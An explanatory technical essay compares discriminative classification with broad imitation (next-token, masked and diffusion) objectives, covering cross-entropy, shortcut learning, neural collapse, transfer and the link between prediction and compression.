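# Broad imitation and narrow classification as training objectives, and what each teaches a model

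## The two training objectives and how they differ

A training objective is the rule that scores a machine-learning model while it learns. The model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time to improve the score. Most neural networks in use today learned from one of two kinds of objective, or from both in turn. A discriminative objective trains a model to give the right label for an input, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "toxic" or "acceptable" for a comment. An imitation objective trains a model to assign high probability to the data itself, such as all the text in a corpus. In practice, the model learns to predict each next word in a text or restore each missing pixel in an image.

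Two networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs, can learn different features and make different errors if one is trained to name the animal in each photograph and the other to reproduce the photograph. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between classifiers and models trained by imitation comes from the objective. Models trained by imitation have usually also learned from far more varied data, and that variety alone might explain much of the difference.

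### Four probabilities

Let x be the input, say a comment on a website, and y its label, "toxic" or "acceptable". Four probabilities connect them:

- p(y|x) is the probability of the label given the input: how likely a moderator is to call this comment toxic.
- p(x) is the probability of the input on its own: how often this comment turns up among all comments.
- p(x|y) is the probability of the input within one class: how often it turns up among toxic comments.
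- p(x,y) is the joint probability: how often this comment and this label occur together.

The joint probability is the product of p(y|x) and p(x), so in logarithms the two add up:

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y|x) + \log p(x)$$

Suppose one comment in a thousand consists of the single word "idiot", and moderators mark nine in ten of those as toxic. If x is the comment and y is the label "toxic", then in base 2, log p(x) is about −9.97 and log p(y|x) is about −0.15, for a total of about −10.12. Nearly all of that total comes from the comment. A discriminative objective trains a model only on log p(y|x). An imitation objective trains it on log p(x), and also on log p(y|x) if the label appears next to the comment in the training text.

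An ordinary classifier can be trained on both terms. Its last layer produces one raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Adding 5 to every score for a given photograph leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores can be used for something else. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) uses it to estimate log p(x), up to a constant, and trains one network on both terms. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network labelled 92.9% of test images correctly and could also generate new ones. A purely discriminative network of the same family reached 95.8%, but most of that gap came from a normalisation step that the researchers had removed from their network; without it, the plain classifier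 scored 93.6%. The two objectives are therefore compatible, at least on small images, although standard classifier training does not optimise p(x).

A generative classifier computes p(y|x) indirectly. It models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs in each class, and then applies Bayes' rule: p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan quote Vladimir Vapnik's advice against this approach: "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". The advice suits cases where the question the model must answer is known in advance.

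### Cross-entropy loss

Both kinds of objective commonly use the same penalty. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a language model reads the sentence from left to right and gives each word, just before it comes, the following probability:

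| Word that came | Probability given to it | Penalty, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| really | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| like | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| chocolate | 1/64 | 6 bits |

The total is 16 bits and the average is 4. Researchers more often use natural logarithms, which give an average of 2.77 for the same predictions, and call the result cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity undoes the logarithm, so here it is 2⁴ = 16, as if the model had faced 16 equally likely words each time. If further training raised the probability of "chocolate" from 1/64 to 1/4, the average would fall to 3 bits and the perplexity to 8. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) points out that the total is also the least space in which a program with access to the model could store the sentence.

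The general form of cross-entropy is −Σ q(v) log p(v), which compares the true distribution q with the model's distribution p over every possible next word v. In training, q(v) is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word, so the sum reduces to the single logarithm in the table. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 21* (2025) works through this step.

Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero on new text. *Probabilistic Models* (2026), a set of course notes from Ontario Tech University, shows that minimising the loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. The divergence can fall to zero, but the loss also includes the uncertainty in the data, since nobody can be sure that "chocolate" and not "coffee" comes next. Labels are usually less uncertain. A clear photograph of a leopard has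 one right answer, so a good classifier's loss on it can be close to zero.

Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between models that split text differently. Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a second model splits "chocolate" into two tokens and gives the sentence the same overall probability, its average is 16/5 = 3.2 bits per token instead of 4, though its predictions are no better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity as a common measure for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but objected that differences in tokens and training data distort the comparison.

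### One training step in four kinds of model

Both objectives use the same basic training step. The model computes an output, the loss measures how bad it is, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed, so that each can shift slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The objectives differ in the input, the prediction and the penalty.

AlexNet, the image classifier that *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced in 2012, takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. It outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each class in a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the picture shows a leopard and the network gives "leopard" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. The animal's pose, the grass and the light affect the loss only by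 changing that probability.

A next-token predictor takes in a sequence of tokens and, at each position, gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary on the basis of the tokens before it. The penalty is the cross-entropy at every position. By the chain rule of probability these predictions multiply into the probability of the whole sequence:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

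The penalties therefore add up to exactly −log p(x), and a 1,000-token passage supplies 1,000 of them in a single pass. The model makes each prediction from the real preceding text, never from its own guesses. Behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to act by predicting what a demonstrator did in each situation, works the same way.

A masked model learns to predict missing pieces of the data. For BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, the training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage, replaces most of them with a blank symbol, and applies the cross-entropy penalty only at the picked positions. BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap. The image version hides square patches, often three quarters of the picture, and the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values. Unlike next-token predictions, these predictions do not multiply neatly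 into one value of p(x), but the model is still trained to predict the data itself.

Diffusion models, which underlie many image generators, learn to remove noise. The training program takes a clean image x₀, draws a random noise level t, and mixes the image with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1. The picture is almost clean when ᾱ_t is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, often with a caption, and predicts the noise, one number for every colour value of every pixel. The penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. Faint noise hides mostly texture, while heavy noise also hides the layout and subject of the picture. With suitable weights on the noise levels, the penalty gives an upper bound on −log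 p(x), which is why it counts as an imitation objective even though no probability appears in it. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

### What the model predicts, and how much of it

Formally, a next-token predictor is also a classifier. Its input is the preceding text, its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it uses the same output layer and loss as AlexNet. The gpt-oss models predict one of 201,088 tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, while AlexNet assigns each photograph one of 1,000 classes. The two objectives therefore differ in what the model predicts and how much of it. For AlexNet, people looked at the training photographs and gave each one a single label. A language model's targets come from the text itself, and every token serves as a target before it joins the input for the next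 prediction.

Training objectives differ in two independent ways. A model is generative if its target is the data, and discriminative if its target is a decision about the data. The target is broad or narrow depending on the variety of things it covers.

| | Narrow target | Broad target |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | A network trained to tell cats from dogs | CLIP, trained to match images from the web with their captions |
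| Generative | A diffusion model trained on photographs of two bird species | A language model trained to predict every next token of web text |

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has a broad training objective but not a generative one. It learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the loss is the cross-entropy on picking the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. CLIP is discriminative because it produces neither pixels nor words. But captions mention dog breeds, painters, street signs and football clubs, and telling one caption from 32,767 others requires features for all of these. If CLIP resembles a language model more than a cat-and-dog classifier, breadth is a likelier explanation than generation. Breadth is a matter of degree, and the ImageNet competition's 1,000 classes, 120 of which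 are dog breeds, fall somewhere in the middle.

### How much information a target carries

A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. The competition's training set from 2012 onward has 1,281,167 images with one label each, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The labels therefore hold at most 12.8 million bits in total, or about 1.6 megabytes. AlexNet had 60 million weights, so this comes to at most about a fifth of a bit per weight. Its designers estimated that each label supplied 10 bits of constraint. They found this too little to prevent overfitting (fitting the peculiarities of the training images), so they added shifted and mirrored copies of the images to the training set.

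A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits of information, and one from the gpt-oss vocabulary up to 17.6. At 15.6 bits each, about 820,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, carry as much information as all the ImageNet labels. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens. At the same 15.6 bits each, one trillion tokens carry up to 1.95 terabytes, about 1.2 million times as much as the labels. CLIP's task is closer to the language model's by this measure, since the right caption out of 32,768 carries up to 15 bits per image.

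These are maximums, which a target reaches only when all the options are equally likely. The labels start out near their maximum because the classes are similar in size, with between 732 and 1,300 training images each. Ordinary text is well below its maximum. In the example above, "like" carried only one bit.

A training target with more bits does not necessarily carry more useful information. At 8 bits per colour value, a photograph of AlexNet's input size takes up 1.2 million bits before compression, about 120,000 times as many as its label, but much of that records grain, lighting and the position of individual blades of grass. The label is a human judgement about what matters in the picture. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that images of dogs, or of elephants, in quite different poses produced similar numbers in AlexNet's last hidden layer, even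 though their pixels hardly matched. It adds that autoencoders, networks trained to compress an input and restore it, tended to retrieve pictures with similar edges when applied to raw pixels, whether or not the subjects had anything in common. That remark concerned autoencoders from 2011 and is weak evidence about today's much larger imitation-trained networks, but it is enough to rule out ranking objectives by counting bits.

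### From labels to imitation

Labelled classification was the leading approach in the years after 2012. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet competition by leaving the right label out of its five most probable answers for only 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It learned only from labelled images. Its designers expected unsupervised pre-training to help but left it out for simplicity. Language models later used such pre-training on a large scale. From 2018, OpenAI trained its GPT series first to predict the next token in unlabelled text and then on particular tasks. Developers now call this later stage post-training and base it on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 and then ran thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. In Raschka's summary, a model gains knowledge in pre-training and post-training makes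 that knowledge accessible.

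## What a classifier learns, and why it can stop early

A classifier can lower its loss by using any feature of a photograph that helps predict the right class, such as a cow's outline, the texture of its hide or the grass under its feet. Once the classifier gives the right class a high probability, the photograph has almost no further effect on the weights. The classifier can therefore finish training without learning much about the animals it labels.

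### How the error signal fades

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs. In 900 of them, the cow stands on grass or the camel on sand, so the background gives the right answer. In the other 100, the backgrounds are swapped. The animal's shape gives the right answer in all 1,000, but the background's color is easier to learn.

Let s be the amount by which the network's score for the right animal exceeds its score for the wrong one. Softmax turns this into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for the right animal, and the slope of the loss is

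$$\frac{d(-\ln p)}{ds} = -(1-p)$$

The size of this slope, 1 − p, is the error signal that backpropagation carries back to the weights. An untrained network gives each animal a probability of 0.5, so the signal is 0.5. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.01. If the shape is equally visible in every photograph, the pressure to use it is the sum of the signals over all 1,000:

| Stage of training | Signal from each of the 900 | Signal from each of the 100 | Total pressure to learn shape |
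|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Background learned, nothing else | 0.1 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Every photograph at 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |

If the network uses only the background, it does best by giving the background's answer a probability of 0.9. There is still a good deal of pressure to learn the shape at that stage, half of it from the 100 exceptions. But a large network can also memorise the exceptions, using a fence post in one picture and a lens flare in another. If it does, and its confidence in the right answer rises to 0.99 on all the photographs, the pressure to learn the shape falls to 2% of its starting level.

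*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which features that appear in many examples use up the error signal that rarer features would need. In its cat-and-dog example, the network learned overall light intensity but not whiskers or outlines, although these were still in the pictures. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a simpler case with two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, the network used the horizontal coordinate almost alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

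### The preference for large margins

The network may not learn the animal's shape from a faint signal even in a long training run, though in principle it could. A result about linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, helps explain why it may not.

If some setting of the weights already classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights doubles every s and lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights keep growing. Only their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights approach the direction with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. For a confident prediction the loss is roughly e⁻ˢ, so an example with s = 5 has about 148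 times the loss of one with s = 10. If the weights double, it has about 22,000 times the loss. Almost all the remaining training signal therefore comes from the examples closest to the boundary. The direction converges very slowly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly growth in the weights, with a gradual rotation towards the large-margin solution.

The largest-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. This favours features with large values. A feature with values of +10 and −10 needs a weight of only 0.1 to reach a score of 1, while one with values of +1 and −1 needs a weight of 1, even if it is more reliable.

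Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested a numerical version of the cow-and-camel problem. Each of their 1,000 training examples had 300 numbers. One was a shortcut with values of ±10 that matched the label 90% of the time, one had values of ±1 and always matched, and the other 298 were random noise. A linear model classified all the training examples correctly. On new data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training set, although the reliable number alone would have given 100%. The model used the shortcut for most training examples and used noise to fit the ones where the shortcut was wrong. It had fewer weights than training examples, so excess capacity does not explain the failure.

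Puli and colleagues attribute the model's reliance on the shortcut to the pull towards large margins. They dispute the starvation account because a key assumption of its proof fails in this simple problem, yet the model still relies on the shortcut. Both accounts support a penalty on large scores, which *Gradient Starvation* had proposed. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.7%. On a set of online comments in which mentions of certain identities were correlated with the label "toxic", worst-group accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.8%. Neither training nor tuning used any information about which feature was the shortcut. Part of the problem therefore lies in the usual loss function, and a different discriminative objective can do better with the same labels.

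### Shortcuts before and after deep learning

People knew of such failures long before neural networks. In 1904 a horse named Hans became famous for tapping out answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof, but was later found to be reacting to unconscious cues from the trainer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups cases like this under the name "shortcut learning". In one, rats seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were smelling the paint. In another, an image classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

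"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differs systematically. In its example, a small network was trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have separated the two classes. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because the shapes appeared in the same locations there.

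Geirhos and colleagues link shortcuts to discriminative learning in particular. They argue that a classifier can use any feature that suffices to tell the classes apart, and that its training does not require it to represent how the parts of a realistic cow fit together. They add that cross-entropy encourages networks "to stop learning once a simple predictor is found". But in one of their examples, broad imitation did not prevent a model from learning a shortcut on a narrow labelled task. BERT had been pre-trained on masked text, yet when it was trained on a dataset of arguments in which the word "not" often gave away the answer, it learned to use that cue.

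### Shape against texture

The best-known attempt to measure which features an image classifier uses is the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). They used style transfer to give one object the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and made 1,280 of these images from 16 everyday categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category, and four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The score counts only answers that named either the shape's category or the texture's.

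People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, AlexNet in 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a deeper and later classifier, in 22.1%. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. Its design, labels and kind of objective were the same, so the original preference for texture came largely from which cues were enough to predict the label in the original photographs. Very small cues were often enough, since a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels put the right label among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

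Later work has weakened the conclusion about texture. The test images have texture on the background as well as the object, and *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily with the amount of texture in the image. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the score itself, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks (the family of AlexNet and ResNet-50) answer with any of their labels, the networks recognised on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. When they limited the answers to the test's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. The share of shape answers is therefore about 16% or 40%, depending on which labels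 are allowed.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They smoothed away texture, or cut the picture into tiles and shuffled them. Shuffling nine large tiles disrupts the overall shape, while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

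| | Texture smoothed | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| DeiT | 93% | 94% | 73% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 relied mostly on local shape. It needed recognisable parts of the animal, but could do without the arrangement of the whole and much of the texture. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the pictures in more varied ways, removed much of this weakness in a network of the same design. Some of the gain may be superficial, because some of these alterations resemble the shuffling in the test.

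CLIP came closest to people, which fits the idea that a broad target produces broader features even when it is discriminative. But DeiT, an image transformer designed to learn from ImageNet labels alone, was close behind. Burgert and colleagues also found that classifiers of medical images relied more on colour, and classifiers of aerial and satellite images more on texture. The general claim that classifiers use texture is therefore too strong. The features they use depend on what separates the classes in their data, and can change a good deal with how they are trained.

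### Neural collapse

Classifiers also change in a regular way if training continues after they have stopped making errors on the training set. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It concerns the last hidden layer, whose numbers are the network's final representation of the image before it computes the class scores. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, set out its two main properties:

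- The representations of all training images in a class converge on a single point, the class mean.
- The class means spread out as evenly as possible. Measured from their common centre, they have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the cosine of each angle is −1/(K−1) for K classes.

Three class means lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four at the corners of a tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, every pair of means is almost at a right angle. This arrangement gives the last layer the largest possible margins, so collapse fits the preference described above.

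Complete collapse would discard everything about an image except its class. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) give an example in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Suppose a network learns only to separate two groups of five classes, and it maps every image, including new ones, to one of two points. A later classifier that uses these points cannot exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes, because it can only guess among the five in each group.

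The researchers found that in real networks, training images collapsed in many settings, but new images kept a substantial spread. More collapse still went with worse transfer. They trained one network to tell odd from even handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and another to tell four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, and saved copies during training. They then retrained each copy to recognise the individual digits or the eight vehicle and animal classes. Copies that had collapsed further reached lower accuracy, even though retraining could adjust the whole network. Those copies had presumably also trained for longer, so collapse may not have been the only cause.

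Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had reached a more favourable view. They measured how tightly two classes cluster with the ratio

$$V = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means and σ₁² and σ₂² are the total variances around them. If V is small for a pair of new classes, a few labelled examples are enough to locate their means, and assigning each image to the nearest mean gives few errors. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, froze them, and fitted a simple linear classifier to five new classes at a time, with as few as one example of each. Networks trained on more classes clustered the new classes more tightly and classified them more accurately. Their theory predicts this, provided that the new classes are of the same general kind as the old.

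That condition largely reconciles the two papers. In the 2021 experiments, the new classes were separate from the old ones, as when a network trained on 60 kinds of object has to tell five others apart. The 2022 experiments instead used subdivisions of the old classes, and training had pulled the subdivisions of each class together. Li and colleagues likewise found that transfer tended to be better when the new task's data clustered tightly, while clustering of the original training data did not reliably predict transfer.

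Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, make the condition more exact. When a classifier assigns images to the nearest of two class means, only variation along the line between the means can cause an error. They therefore replace V with

$$\tilde V = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma\,u}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

where u is the direction of that line and Σ describes how the class varies in every direction. Suppose the means are 10 apart, each class has a variance of 1 along the line, and it has a variance of 9 in each of 100 other directions. Then V is about 9, which looks hopeless, but Ṽ is 0.01. With enough labelled examples to locate the means, the error rate is at most 4Ṽ, or 4%.

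In four kinds of network trained on images without labels, Ṽ fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while V changed much less. The four included a masked image model, which learns by imitation, and SimCLR, a discriminative method that learns to match two altered versions of the same picture. Both kept plenty of variation that one task did not need but another might. In a further test on artificial pictures, the directions that separated colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds became nearly perpendicular, so one representation could serve all four tasks.

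On this account, collapse helps a new task if it reduces variation along the lines between the new classes while keeping their means apart, and harms the task if it merges the means. Training a classifier to separate odd digits from even ones draws 3 and 5 towards the same point, so the distance in the denominator of Ṽ shrinks and Ṽ can rise even as the total variation falls. This explanation of the earlier results is an inference, because Luthra and colleagues studied self-supervised networks, not classifiers trained on labels.

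### The transfer record of ImageNet classifiers

Networks trained on ImageNet's labels learned more than the labels themselves, as shown by their use as a standard starting point for other work for about a decade after AlexNet. Researchers usually removed the trained network's last layer and trained a small new one on the new task, sometimes adjusting the rest as well. Galanti and colleagues list object detection, outlining objects in a scene, fine-grained classification and medical imaging among the uses. Ordinary classifiers also performed about as well as methods designed for learning from few examples. Galanti and colleagues compared them on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset, where a model had to distinguish five new classes after seeing five examples of each. A plain classifier by Tian and colleagues reached 79.6%, compared with 78.6% for MetaOptNet, a specialised method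 with the same type of network.

Shortcuts did limit this success. Geirhos and colleagues used their ResNet-50 networks as the basis for an object detector. With the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the detector scored 70.7 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. With a network trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures, and then again on ordinary ones, it scored 75.1, although that network's accuracy on ImageNet was less than one percentage point higher. Features learned from ordinary labelled photographs were useful well beyond ImageNet, but features that relied less on texture were even more useful.

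One reason for the good record may be that collapse is strongest in the last hidden layer. In a preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues found that earlier layers collapsed later and less, which would leave them with information that the final layer had lost. The number of classes probably matters more. A network may tell cows from camels by the grass around them, but to tell apart 120 breeds of dog it needs features of ears, coats and muzzles. Even a fully collapsed network could keep almost 10 bits about each image if it had 1,000 classes, compared with 1 bit if it had two. Finer labels also contain the coarser ones, since a network that can name the breed can name the species. The experiments with 5 to 60 training classes support the part of this argument about the number of classes. CLIP is a more extreme case because almost every image in its training data has its own caption, which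 leaves few large classes whose members the training could merge.

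## What predicting the whole of the data makes a model represent

A next-token predictor takes longer than a classifier to run out of things to learn. Once it has learned spelling and grammar, it gets little further error signal from tokens that depend only on these, but its error on tokens that depend on facts, arithmetic or the state of a game is as high as before. To predict those tokens, the model needs some internal stand-in for whatever produced them. This is the main reason to expect broad imitation to teach a model more than classification does.

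### A balance at the end of a ledger

Suppose the training text includes ledgers, each with an opening balance, a list of payments and a four-digit closing balance. A model that treats all 10,000 four-digit strings as equally likely gives the right balance a probability of 1/10,000, so its loss is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats (the unit of loss in natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). A model that adds up the payments can give the right balance a probability near 1, which makes its loss almost zero.

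If the payments are small, the opening and closing balances usually have the same first two digits. A model that copies those digits has only two left to guess, for a loss of 4.6 nats, so it gets half of the possible gain without doing any arithmetic.

If one such balance appears per 1,000 tokens, learning to add lowers the average loss by only 9.2/1,000, or about 0.009 nats per token. A model whose average loss is 2 nats would improve by less than half a percent. It could make the same gain with no new ability by raising the probability of every correct token by 0.9%, for instance from 20% to 20.2%. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ in whether they can add, which matters when forecasting abilities from loss. During training, the error signal at the balance stays near its maximum until the model finds a better method, but it comes from only one token in 1,000.

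### Prediction as compression

A more general version of the argument comes from data compression. A program can shrink a file only by using regularities in it, so the size of the compressed file measures how much regularity the program found. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this idea in 2023 to explain why training without labels works, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024).

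A method called arithmetic coding turns a language model into a compressor. In the earlier example, the model gave the words of "I really like chocolate" probabilities of 1/16, 1/32, 1/2 and 1/64.

1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the words in the vocabulary, in a fixed order. Each word gets a stretch as wide as its probability, so "I" might get the stretch from 0.25 to 0.3125.
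2. It divides that stretch among the possible second words, and "really" gets 1/32 of it. It then does the same for "like" and "chocolate".
3. The final stretch is 2⁻¹⁶ wide. The encoder stores a binary number that falls inside it, which takes 17 bits.

A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions and checks at each step which word's stretch contains the number. The code for a text x is at most −log₂ p(x) + 2 bits long. The 2 extra bits apply once to the whole text, so for a long text the file size is practically equal to the total loss.

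*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used Chinchilla 70B, a model that DeepMind had trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It compressed patches of ImageNet photographs to 48% of their original size and recorded speech to 21%, according to the paper's results table (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A network with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17% but made the images and speech more than twice as large. Chinchilla was both larger and more broadly trained than this network, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and breadth.

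These figures do not include the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and each test file was one gigabyte, so the model might have stored much of the text it compresses. Greene therefore used news articles from 2026, published after the release of the Qwen3 models that compressed them. The model with 14 billion weights needed 0.60 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.03 for the standard program gzip. *tufazip* (He, 2026) removed the problem of the weights almost entirely. Its network of 163 million weights kept learning while it compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia. The decoder repeats the same learning, so the file does not need to contain the final weights. The compressed file took up 105.39 megabytes, including the decoder and 4.33 megabytes of starting weights. By Delétang and colleagues' figures, gzip needs about 323 megabytes for the same text. Nearly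 all of the saving must therefore come from regularities that the network found in the text.

### The theorem on order-preserving compressors

Delétang and colleagues also tried the reverse conversion, using gzip to generate images. They gave each possible next symbol a higher probability the less it lengthened the compressed file. The images were much noisier than Chinchilla's. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) worked out when such a conversion must succeed, proving that next-token predictors are equivalent to order-preserving compressors, in which a text that comes earlier in dictionary order also has an earlier code.

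Suppose a model's expected loss on a whole text is δ bits above the lowest possible. Arithmetic coding, which preserves order, turns the model into a compressor within δ + 2 bits of the shortest possible average length. Conversely, an order-preserving compressor within δ bits of the shortest length can be turned into a next-token predictor within δ bits of the lowest loss.

This second direction works by feeding random bits to the decompressor. A text with a 16-bit code comes out with a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁶, so the loss on it is at most 16 bits. Texts that begin with "I really" are neighbours in dictionary order, so their codes are neighbours too, and a quick search finds where their range starts and ends. The width of that range gives the probability of "I really". Dividing the width for "I really like" by the width for "I really" gives the probability that "like" comes next.

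The conversion by Delétang and colleagues works one symbol at a time, and its code lengths are whole numbers of bits. If the data consist of zeros and ones in a ratio of 3 to 2, the conversion can only use ratios such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. This mismatch wastes at least 0.014 bits per symbol, which adds up to at least 14 bits over 1,000 symbols.

The order of the data affects how well a model can predict it if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do. Suppose a file contains a million random-looking digits computed from a short key, followed by the key. A compressor can store the key and recompute the digits. A next-token predictor has to predict the digits before it reaches the key, and it cannot work out the key from them, so it incurs the full loss on every digit. Mazor and colleagues proved that if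 one-way functions exist, there are data that some efficient compressor shrinks perfectly but on which every efficient predictor has an excess loss proportional to the length of the text.

The example also shows a limit to the argument that a model must represent the structure behind its data to predict it well. A very simple process produced the digits, but a next-token predictor cannot benefit from knowing that. Imitation rewards a model for representing the source only where the model can infer it from the earlier text with a feasible amount of computation. The theorem also concerns only the size of the loss, and networks with the same loss may compute their predictions differently.

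### What training discards

Arithmetic coding lets a decoder recover every word of a text, but a network's representation of the text can be lossy, because it needs to keep only the information that helps predict what comes next. In *i am, myself, a lossy compression* (2026), Conklin compares this to saving a 25-megabyte photograph as a 3-megabyte JPEG, with no difference that most people would notice.

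*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information a model's representations held about the preceding tokens and how much about the following ones. In an ideal compression, all the information kept about the preceding tokens is also information about the following ones, so the ratio of following to preceding information is 1. The paper tracked OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. At first, the model's representations gained information about the following tokens. Later, as the loss levelled off, they lost information about the preceding tokens but kept most of what they held about the following ones, and the ratio moved towards 1. A version with 32 billion weights developed in the same way, but one with 1 billion completed the first phase and then drifted slowly away from the ideal.

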